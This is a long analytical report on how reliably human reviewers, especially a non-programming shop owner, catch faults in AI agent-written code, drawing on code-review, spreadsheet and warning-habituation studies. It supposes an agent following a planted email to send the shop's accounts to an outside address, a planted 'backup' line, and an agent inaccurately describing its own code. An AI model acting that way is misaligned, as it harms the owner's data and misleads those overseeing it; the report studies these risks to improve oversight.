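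Butler and colleagues measured ratings and counted comments but did not calculate a detection rate. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, yet some participants left no comments on them, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

The experiments by Singh and Butler varied what reviewers believed about the code's origin. To test Spinellis's argument, researchers would need to compare how often reviewers catch similar faults in code actually written by people and by agents. His explanation fits earlier research. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites several studies in which people judged code by its readability, plausibility or test results rather than its correctness. The effect of complexity has experimental support, but the claim that AI-written faults are harder to spot is still an informed opinion.

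The shop owner can't tell plausible code from implausible code, so this danger affects her less directly. She relies on the agent's English description, which a language model also wrote and which may be just as plausible. A job title influenced the Microsoft engineers' judgment even though they could read the code, and someone who can't read it has little besides the description to go on.

### From experts to the shop owner

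More than half of the developers who were specifically looking for security problems missed the private details in the error log. A person who can't read code would be unlikely to do better with the same 160 lines, so the experts' results may be an upper limit on what non-experts would find.

This inference seems right for faults that are visible only in the code, but the experts' results suggest a limit only on how far the owner's d can exceed her f. They don't suggest a limit on d itself, because she could raise it simply by refusing more changes.

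Experience made little difference among the 30 hired developers, but this is only weak evidence that expertise is unimportant, because the comparison included nobody without development experience. In the vacation experiment, years of professional experience had no significant effect either. Developers were more likely to find the vulnerability if they reviewed code more often or actively considered security when writing it, and the shop owner does neither.

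The experiments may underestimate what experts can do, because the participants had no stake in the code and most were not security specialists. While preparing *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues showed the code to two security engineers, and both identified the two vulnerabilities without first reading the checklist. Two people are too few to give a detection rate, but a specialist who is looking for security holes may well find more than the average developer. This is a good reason to have a specialist check a script that handles sensitive information, though the owner would still be no better at reading it herself.

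The inference fails completely for misunderstood requests, such as the mix-up between bills due and bills received. Fagan's inspectors could catch this type of fault only because somebody had written down what the program was supposed to do. Here only the owner fully knows what she wanted, so an expert would have to ask her.

Other faults lie in between. Most developers missed the negative vacation days, even after the warning. An office manager who had never seen code might still think to ask what happens if somebody enters minus five, and she would know at once from the result that the company shouldn't be paying the employee. The planted line in the invoice script is similar. An expert could find it but believe the comment beside it. The owner would never find the line, but she would know that she hadn't asked for a backup.

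A reviewer's overall detection rate therefore depends on which faults the agent tends to make. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner catches 80% of misunderstandings and no security holes, while an expert who has never spoken to her catches 5% of misunderstandings and 46% of security holes. If the two kinds of fault were equally common, the owner would catch 40% of all faults and the expert about 25%. If 90% of faults were security holes, the owner would catch 8% and the expert about 42%.

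## How size, speed and volume limit a review

The developers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues each had about 150 lines to read and no other work waiting. A programmer at work may receive ten times as much code in one change, or a dozen small changes in a day. Much of the usual advice about how much code a person can review comes from one study at Cisco that ended in May 2006.

### The Cisco study

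AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. For ten months, 50 developers working on MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing system, reviewed every change before adding it to the shared code. Smart Bear, which ran the study with Cisco, supplied a web tool that showed the old and new code side by side and recorded how many lines each reviewer read and for how long. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that the reviewers held no meetings and used no printouts, so this was the lightweight kind of review that replaced Fagan's inspections.

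Smart Bear advised reviewing fewer than 200 to 400 lines at a time, reading fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers had reported far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than 200 lines or when they read quickly. Smart Bear concluded that a person going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

Smart Bear sold the review tool, and the article acknowledges leaving out the statistical methods. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* discusses the longer account in the company's book. Smart Bear didn't consider the tool's defect records reliable enough, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects from their discussions. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so improving a variable name counted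 as much as correcting a wrong total. The reviews averaged 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of them found none.

The totals are also a little odd, because 3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews averages 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few enormous changes may account for much of this, but some of Cisco's developers must have worked outside the limits now named after the company.

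The bigger problem is the measure, defects found per thousand lines. According to Conley, Smart Bear also found that reviewers discovered defects at a roughly constant hourly rate, whatever the size of the change, and advised teams to expect about 15 an hour. If that is right, defects found per thousand lines must fall as changes get longer, unless reviewers spend proportionally more time on them. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects in an hour and always stops there, and the code contains 50 defects per thousand lines, the article's minimum for new code.

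| Lines to review | Defects present | Found in one hour | Found per 1,000 lines | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 38 | 75% |
| 800 | 40 | 15 | 19 | 38% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 15 | 9 | 19% |

This reviewer works equally well on every line she reaches. The share of defects she finds falls only because she spends no more time on long changes than on short ones. If she spent four separate hours on the 1,600 lines, she would find 60 of the 80 defects, the same 75% as before. So the Cisco data support a limit on how much code a person can review in an hour, but they are weak evidence that a long change is harder to review, line for line, than a short one.

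The evidence on speed has a similar weakness. In 87% of cases where reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per thousand lines than average. But a review that finds nothing is always below average, and 61% of all the sampled reviews found nothing, so a high percentage was likely at any speed. Finding fewer defects may also be what made the reviews faster, since reviewers stop to think and write a comment when they find one.

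The better evidence for the one-hour limit is Conley's report that effectiveness in the full study dropped sharply after about an hour, which fits common experience of work that takes concentration. The article instead derives the limit from the other two, arguing that nobody should review for more than an hour because nobody should read more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour. That doesn't follow, because reading 400 lines at that speed or slower takes at least an hour, and a careful person reading 200 lines an hour would need two.

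In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change before anyone else read it, and reviewers found almost no defects in these changes. Smart Bear believed that the authors had noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. It examined a sample of these reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code. Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less inclined to disagree, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the study doesn't report. The shop owner's agent always explains its code, but the Cisco data doesn't show whether that should reassure her.

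### Reading speed, memory and order

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides better evidence on speed. It uses records from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log their time and defects and review their own work. In two sets of 371 and 246 programs, review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for developers' ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

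This supports reading slowly, at a speed below Smart Bear's limit. But these programmers were checking code they had just written. Someone reading a stranger's or an agent's script first has to work out what each part is for, and might need to go even more slowly.

Long changes also strain memory. *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 participants. Reviews were more effective when the changes were small. People with more working memory, which holds information during a task, were better at finding faults that involve separate parts of the code, but memory made little difference for other faults. In the invoice script, a fault involving separate parts might arise if line 20 converted every amount to cents and line 150 added a delivery charge in euros. Both lines look fine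 alone, and a reviewer will notice the error only if she still remembers the first when she reaches the second.

The order in which a tool shows the files can also matter. Most review tools list them alphabetically, and according to slides by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews. To test how file order affects fault finding, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 participants to review five short files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

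Because of one fault, customers at membership level 2 did not get a discount described in the comment above the code. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found this fault, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other fault charged British customers twice the correct shipping rate. 52% found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet roughly three quarters of the participants told Fregnan and colleagues they thought position had not affected their result.

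The effect looks much weaker in everyday projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 changes from 182 open-source projects, each involving at least two files. They counted a file as faulty if the next change to it was a bug fix. In first position, 56.7% of files were faulty, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. This crude measure could hide a stronger effect, because a bug fix may repair something much older than the change under review.

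Reviewers paid less attention to each file as changes grew. For each additional file in a change, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. Files that later needed a fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments, so a comment didn't mean that a file was safe. Reviewers may have commented more on those files because they could see that they were complicated.

### When small changes help

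At Google, the usual example of a company that keeps changes small, the median change was 24 lines (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, *Modern Code Review*, 2018), which a reviewer can read in about five minutes at 300 lines an hour. Google also requires approval from someone responsible for the part of the code that the change affects, so the reviewer usually knows what the surrounding code does. A friend seeing the shop owner's script for the first time would have 180 unfamiliar lines to deal with, even if the latest change affected only 24 of them.

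Small changes can help reviewers by keeping unrelated work separate. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 developers and students reviewed changes to a small arcade game. Half received a new feature and a reorganization of existing code in one change, and the other half received the same code as two separate changes. The second group reported fewer problems that weren't real, but they didn't find more of the actual defects or understand the purpose of the code any better.

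Splitting the change may have lowered f, the false alarm rate, without raising d, the detection rate. That would still be useful, since a user who raises fewer false alarms keeps more of her working tools. But with only 14 people in each group, di Biase and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate improvement in d. They also split the change into just two parts, so the experiment shows little about dividing a very large change into many.

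Very small changes may also have a disadvantage. In the data from Rahman, Codabux and Roy, more than 60% of files in changes with two or three files later needed a fix, compared with 35% in changes with ten files and about 59% in those with more than twenty. They suggest that a reviewer of a very small change may see too little of the program to judge the change's effects. Another possible explanation is that small changes are more common in troublesome code. The low figure for ten files is such an outlier that aiming for that size would be unwise.

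The more serious danger is that several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the shop owner's agent makes the following changes over six weeks:

1. It saves a copy of each summary in a folder called "outbox", so that she can find old ones.
2. It adds a step that emails any file in the outbox to the addresses in a settings file. At this point the settings file is empty.
3. It adds one address to the settings file, with the note "accountant".

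A careful reviewer could have good reasons to approve each change, but together the changes send the shop's accounts to whoever owns that address. This can happen without anyone planning all three, since an agent could make the first two in good faith and the third because of a planted email. Splitting a fault across changes also makes the memory problem worse, because its two halves are now weeks apart instead of 130 lines apart.

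The reviewer would have a better chance if she compared the current skill with the last version she had checked thoroughly, rather than with last week's. All three changes would then appear together, but she would have a longer change to read, which splitting was supposed to avoid.

### How much agents write

A sensible size limit for each change doesn't help much if the number of changes keeps growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (changes submitted for review) they completed. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

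| | Before the June 2025 target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For comparison, the 2,500 Cisco reviews come to about five per developer per month. In the figures from He and colleagues, each developer's monthly output rose from 21 changes of 35 lines to 44 changes of 61 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading that output carefully would take roughly two and a half hours before the rise and nine after it. The true times are probably longer, because a few very large changes would raise the average above the median.

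The number of changes at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment. People with twice as much to read and no extra time are probably reading less carefully, though an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

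The company nevertheless saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed about the same or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human ones, or the human reviews may not have been catching many serious faults. He et al. point out that their measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet, which would include most security holes. The company also had experienced engineers who could repair faults that reviewers missed.

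Human review is even less common in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where many programmers share code. Of these changes, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI tools, and only 16% showed any sign of a human reviewer.

The 16% could be too high or too low. Duma and colleagues counted a change without comments as unreviewed, although somebody may have read and approved it without commenting. They also counted a person as taking part even if she only wrote "thanks" or an instruction to an AI tool to fix something. Such instructions made up 28% of the human comments on these changes.

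Agents don't seem to be the main reason for the lack of review. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare both kinds of change, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. But about a quarter of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, whereas nearly all their comments on human-written changes addressed the change or its author.

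In more recent data from the public projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* covers, the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. If that counts as independent review, ag_written changes get more of it than human-written ones; if not, they get less. Some open-source developers may have become more careful with agents' work, while the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to machines, so neither trend reliably shows what agent users in general do.

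The shop owner is in the same position as that 40.1%, except those developers could read the code. No colleague checks her agent's code after she does, and no project maintainer can reject it.

### The invoice script and a week of changes

At 180 lines, the invoice script is within Smart Bear's size limit. A trained person reading 300 lines an hour would need 36 minutes to review it. At the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk found effective, the review would take 54 minutes, and at 500 lines an hour about 22. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a script that handles a business's mail and accounts. If the weekly summary saves the owner half an hour each week, the time saved will exceed a 36-minute review by the second week.

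This holds only while the script stays the same. Suppose that in a busy week the agent writes two more 180-line scripts and changes 30 lines in each of six older scripts of the same length. Reading the 540 new and changed lines would take 1 hour and 48 minutes. But a reviewer who no longer remembers the older scripts has to reread each one to judge its revision. That makes 1,440 lines, which take 4 hours and 48 minutes, or at least four sessions of the recommended length. These numbers are guesses about one small business, but they illustrate how quickly revisions can come to take more review time than new scripts. They don't include the time needed to discuss and correct faults, or account for how people's attention weakens when they have to approve one thing after another.

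The written instructions also take time to review. Smart Bear advised spending at least five minutes on any change, even a single line. At that pace, the shop owner would need more than four hours to clear a full list of 50 OpenClaw drafts. The drafts are in English, so she could at least read them herself.

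## What people who do not program can judge

The shop owner can't review 180 lines of code, but she can read a page of English. Her agent could explain in plain language what its code does, and she could judge that explanation instead of the code.

### Explanations in plain language

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this idea on ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had degrees and used marketing data at least monthly, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. For each of eight business questions about 27 weeks of sales at a fictional TV company, Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, wrote and ran code and then described its methods and results. Participants read only the descriptions.

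To make participants suspicious, Virk and Liu warned them in a highlighted note with each task that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who performed best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, they caught no flaw consistently. Many of the flaws were noticed by only one person, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the model searched for the prices and advertising spending that would maximize sales, but only within the range the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than before. Most participants also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the holidays, although seasonal sales are a basic part of marketing.

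A person could spot either flaw without knowing any statistics. Of the 79 flaws participants identified, 72.2% involved technical content. Virk and Liu concluded that people had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Some of the participants' criticisms were also wrong. One manager wanted to use more of the data for testing a model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu didn't count such mistakes, so the survey provides no false alarm rate.

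In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's choices easier to notice. They split every answer into separate steps and, for half of the answers each person saw, added two alternative methods for each step. The clearest effect concerned a simple flaw, where the model tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200.

| How the answer appeared | Participants who noticed the flaw |
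|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with technical alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The separate steps seem to have helped, and the alternatives seem to have canceled the benefit, but the groups were tiny. If the layout made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 would still occur about 14% of the time. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so the layout was not the only change. The steps alone made no substantial difference for any other flaw, and participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks. Separate steps are easy to add and probably worth having, but it is unclear whether alternatives help.

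A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make the reader any better at noticing the ones that remained, which might well be subtler.

### Knowing the risk and checking the code

People who don't program seem to know that AI-written code can be faulty. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who had used AI to write code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and their answers did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about quality.

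The groups differed more in how they dealt with AI-written code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it before using it, and about 45% of novices said they often did. Non-developers' answers varied more widely, and they were the only group in which anyone answered "never". When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the error themselves. They also tended to agree that they sometimes gave up because they couldn't understand the AI's code, while professionals tended to disagree.

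These are self-reports, so people may exaggerate how careful they are, and they may mean different things by checking. In all three groups, the typical respondent said they test or review code carefully before using it, but also said they usually run it once to see if it works. For someone who can't read code, a careful review may consist mostly of that one run.

The shop owner may not get much better at checking her agent's work by using it more. Fawzy and colleagues found that people who spent more hours coding without AI checked AI-written code more often, but hours spent having AI write code made no significant difference. Once they accounted for these habits, the group a person belonged to had no significant effect either. Among the non-developers, 46.3% never coded without AI.

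Most non-developers in the survey used ChatGPT, so the results may not apply exactly to people whose agents save and reuse skills. But *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review of 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources, describes similar behavior. Many people skipped testing or asked the AI to check its own code, and some had built products they couldn't repair.

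Studies that directly observe non-programmers are harder to find. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, studied videos of people building software with AI. They considered comparing programmers with non-programmers but dropped the idea because everyone in the videos had programming skills.

### What one programming course adds

The owner could try to learn some programming. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory programming course in Python. In each of five tasks, the students first read a description of a small function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code for that function, written by the model Code Llama, and predicted what the code would actually produce. Half of the code was faulty, and the researchers reminded the students that it might contain bugs.

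Students made all three predictions correctly in 95 of 160 tasks when working from the description, but in only 52 (32.5%) when working from the code. They did much worse when the code was faulty. Some of the faulty functions were only a few lines long. One was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list, but it reversed the letters again at the end, which restored the normal spelling.

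Of the 32 students, 29 wrongly gave the same output for the code as they had for the description at least once. They seem to have been thinking about what the code was supposed to do. Only three said they had assumed the code worked. A student who always assumed this could have done well on the functions that worked without reading them, so even 32.5% may overstate how well the students understood code.

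Predicting exact outputs is harder than deciding whether to refuse a change, and ten students identified exactly where some code departed from its description. But if students fresh from a course had this much trouble with a few lines, a similar course is unlikely to prepare the owner to review 180 lines.

### Spreadsheets and home automation

People without programming training have written spreadsheet formulas for decades. A formula is a small piece of code, but its result appears on the screen and the person checking it often knows the business. This makes spreadsheets a useful test of how much business knowledge can help someone check code.

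*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes an experiment in which 60 information systems students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. Galletta and colleagues reported a similar average of 56% in 1993. According to Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), accountants in Galletta's experiment found slightly more errors than business students did, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones.

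In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) give separate rates for different types of error. They asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to correct a spreadsheet covering payroll, office expenses and future costs.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
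|---|---|---|---|
| Broken company rule, such as overtime pay for an ineligible employee | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Wrong formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Wrong data, such as a negative value or a number stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Spelling or other clerical error | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All errors | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Both groups were best at finding broken rules. The instructions listed the rules, such as which employees could receive overtime, so participants only had to compare the spreadsheet with the list. They were worst at finding clerical errors, which most of the professionals considered irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin with a very similar spreadsheet, 228 students who knew to look for spelling errors found 66% of the clerical ones. The developers whom Braz and colleagues asked to look for security problems also found more when they knew what to look for.

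Participants also had to fix each error, while the shop owner only has to notice a problem to refuse the change. One faulty formula took a figure from the wrong place on another sheet. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, but another 46% noticed the problem and made the wrong correction.

Familiarity could also make people careless. Another formula used a limit of 7,000 instead of the 70,000 in the instructions. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals may have understood the formula so easily that they didn't look closely at the number.

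The owner would probably find far fewer faults in her script, because the spreadsheet users could read the formulas and see the result of each calculation, whereas she sees only the final totals. Panko also warns against relying on a quick look to see whether results seem reasonable, and found no evidence that this substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. The owner may do better than most because she sees similar totals every week, but an error present from the start could look normal to her.

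Home automation lets people write rules with almost no code, such as "if the front door opens after sunset, turn on the hall light". *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports a study in which 153 people were shown a series of such rules, half of which contained bugs. The bugs fell into ten classes, involving problems such as timing and mistaken expectations about how the system worked. For most classes, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it had a bug.

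Rules that are harmless separately can also cause trouble together. If one rule locks a door and another unlocks it in response to the same event, the owner may think the door is locked when it isn't. In a survey about problems like this, which the US National Science Foundation's public repository lists alongside the 2019 study, 447 people had to write policies describing what their devices should and shouldn't do. More than 90% wrote a suitable policy for some situations, but nobody did for others. Participants also didn't necessarily object to the patterns that safety tools flagged as undesirable, so a tool that detects a conflict between two rules may still need to ask the user whether the result is a problem.

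Software can make problems in trigger-action rules easier to find. In *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019) report that warnings and a step-by-step simulation helped 15 users identify and understand these problems.

The home-automation results suggest that the shop owner may understand every sentence on the English page of her skill and still fail to predict what the agent will do, especially if several skills apply to the same email.

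### Why missing steps are hard to notice

People in the first marketing survey noticed something wrong in the AI's answer more often than something missing from it. In one task, the model had to add new factors that would help predict sales, and none of the ten participants named a factor it had missed. Panko's students likewise found omissions much less often than other errors in the spreadsheet.

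Omissions are also hard to notice for the person who makes them. Panko's *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes an experiment in which Allwood recorded 327 errors that students made while solving mathematical problems. The students noticed 83% of their errors in carrying out a calculation and 48% of their errors in choosing a method, but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors made and 29% of those that remained at the end.

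This is probably because a wrong step gives the reader something to question. If the owner reads that the script counts credit notes as invoices, she can compare this with what she knows about credit notes. If the script ignores credit notes, every sentence she reads may be true, and she will notice the problem only if she thinks of credit notes herself and checks whether the explanation mentions them.

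Missing steps are hard for a user to notice while reading an explanation of the code, because she focuses on what the explanation contains. She might do better to first write her own list of what the code should handle, such as credit notes, paper bills and suppliers who charge in another currency. She could then check each item against the explanation, much as participants in the spreadsheet experiment compared payroll entries with the overtime rule. Some missing steps would then appear as mismatches, which people find more easily. This method needs testing, and it can't help with anything she forgets to list.

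### When the agent explains its own code

Virk and Liu reviewed by hand every explanation the marketing participants read, and corrected it where necessary so that it described the code accurately and in accessible language. They also excluded faults that a reader could find only in the code. Their results therefore show how well people judge an accurate explanation. The shop owner, like any ordinary user, wouldn't know whether the explanation was accurate.

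If the explanation is her only source of information, her detection rate is roughly the product of two probabilities:

d = P(the explanation reveals the fault) × P(she notices it, if revealed)

If the explanation reveals half of all faults and she notices half of those, she would catch a quarter of all faults. The first survey's result of 5 out of 10 for the pricing flaw estimates only the chance of noticing a fault that the explanation reveals, and that flaw was unusually simple. Rewriting the explanation in clearer English could raise that chance, but it wouldn't help with a fault that the explanation leaves out.

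The first probability likely depends on the kind of fault. If the agent misunderstood the request, an accurate description of its work should reveal the misunderstanding. If the code contains a bug, the agent may describe what it meant to write rather than what it wrote. For example, it might report that the script converts foreign amounts correctly because it wrote those lines to do that. Zi's students made a similar mistake even with the code in front of them. None of these studies measured how often agents make this mistake, and the best current models may make it much less often than older ones. But when the same model writes both the code and the explanation, one misunderstanding can easily affect both.

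An inaccurate explanation can also be worse than none. Virk and Liu cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations, even when the explanations were wrong. The danger to the owner is greatest if the faulty changes come with the most convincing explanations, because d could then fall below f.

The wording of the description matters too. "Summarizes this week's invoices" would describe both the script the owner wanted and the one that counts bills by arrival date. "Adds up bills that arrived from Monday to Sunday, whatever their due date" would let her see the mistake. Some of the marketing participants asked for this kind of detail. They wanted charts and actual forecasts instead of statistical measures, and one chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results." The owner could ask her agent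 which dates it uses, what it leaves out and where it sends the summary. She would still rely on its answers being accurate, but she could judge them from what she knows about the business.

### Which faults a non-expert can see

The evidence suggests that the owner is more likely to catch some of the five kinds of fault in the invoice script than others. The judgments below apply to an owner who reads the explanation carefully and sees the weekly summary but can't read the code.

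| Fault | What could reveal it to her | Her chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood request | A specific description of what the script includes | Fair to good if the mistake is stated, poor if something is missing |
| Ordinary bug | A total that is clearly wrong | Fair for large errors, poor for small or rare ones |
| Security hole | Almost nothing in the explanation or the totals | Very poor |
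| Too much access | A plain list of what the script can read, change and send | Possibly good if the list is complete |
| Planted instruction | The outside address and what the script sends there | Fair if stated plainly, poor if described as a routine backup |

People who do not program may be able to spot when a script has more access than it needs. Checking a list of permissions resembles checking payroll entries against the overtime rule, where even the students corrected 65% of the errors. This comparison is only suggestive, because none of these experiments tested permissions. The list also needs to be based on the access the script actually has, since the agent might overlook something if it wrote the list from memory.

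A planted instruction is harder for the owner to judge, because the agent may repeat the misleading "backup" comment in its explanation. She never asked for a backup, but she may assume a competent program should make one.

Explanations are least likely to help with security holes. The agent might accurately explain that the script saves each attachment under the file name the sender chose, but the owner wouldn't know why that was dangerous. The agent could tell her, but if it had recognized the danger, it could also have fixed the script.

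## Why approval becomes a habit

The shop owner has a fair chance of catching some faults if she reads her agent's explanations carefully, but she may not keep doing so for long. People pay less attention to a signal that keeps appearing and rarely matters, which is called habituation, so she would notice an approval prompt less each time she saw it. Even when she did notice it, she would be less inclined to look for a fault because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less.

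A user may click "approve" quickly because she has stopped paying attention or because she trusts the agent, and the two causes need different remedies. Redesigning the prompt might win back her attention, but it wouldn't make her doubt an agent that had got twenty weekly summaries right. Those summaries justify some trust in the totals, but not in the script's security or in a different skill the agent wrote yesterday.

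### When a warning keeps coming back

Most of the research on habituation to prompts concerns security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from psychology. The first time people see a warning, they form a mental model of it. After that, they unconsciously compare each new warning with the model, and if the two seem alike, they rely on the model and give the screen less attention.

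People can get used to warnings very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in the visual processing centers dropped dramatically after only the second exposure, according to the summary Schneier (2015) quotes in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

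Vance and colleagues followed 15 people for longer, scanning them for about half an hour a day over five days while a camera tracked their eyes. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

People in a scanner have nothing at stake, so Vance and colleagues also ran an experiment on students' own phones. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store listed what the app could do. The students had to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. They first passed a quiz on the four permissions, and the instructions warned that they could lose their course credit for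 recommending too many dangerous apps.

At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, students who always saw the same warning refused only 55%. Those who saw warnings with changing colors, symbols or animations still refused 76%.

These students knew the right answer, so ignorance can't explain the decline. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third listed a risky permission. A much smaller share of an agent's prompts would probably matter. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted a risky app, and the shop owner could learn the same from a security hole that nobody had exploited yet. But students in both groups could have learned this, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that attention played a part.

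The owner might already be habituated when she sees her first approval prompt. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments on how people who have learned to ignore everyday notifications respond to security warnings. The habit carried over to warnings they had never seen, but less so when the warnings looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different kind of response. A prompt about a new skill should therefore not look like a reminder to install an update.

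### Warnings that people heed

People heed some warnings and ignore others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. When warned that a site might contain malicious software, people continued anyway 7% of the time in Firefox and 23% in Chrome. When warned that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they continued 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

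A likely reason for the difference is that nearly all the malware warnings were correct, while harmless sites with a faulty setup triggered many of the identity warnings. Chrome also repeated the identity warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default saved the user's decision to accept a site. Akhawe and Felt suggest that this repetition may have tired Chrome's users. Chrome users were most likely to dismiss the most common type of identity warning, and they dismissed it fastest, about half the time within 1.7 seconds.

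Asking twice doesn't seem to help much. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an identity warning, and 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide once and then click as often as necessary. If so, the second of the two confirmations that OpenClaw required in June probably added little protection.

People also rarely looked for more information. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of identity warnings. If the owner has to click a skill's name to see what it does, she may never click it.

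### Phone permissions

As suggested in the previous section, the owner might be able to judge a plain list of what a script can reach. Android phones used to show such a list before users installed an app. In a survey reported in *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), 17.5% of 308 Android users said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

Felt and colleagues also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know they existed. Of the ten who knew but didn't look, three said they used to. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many did.

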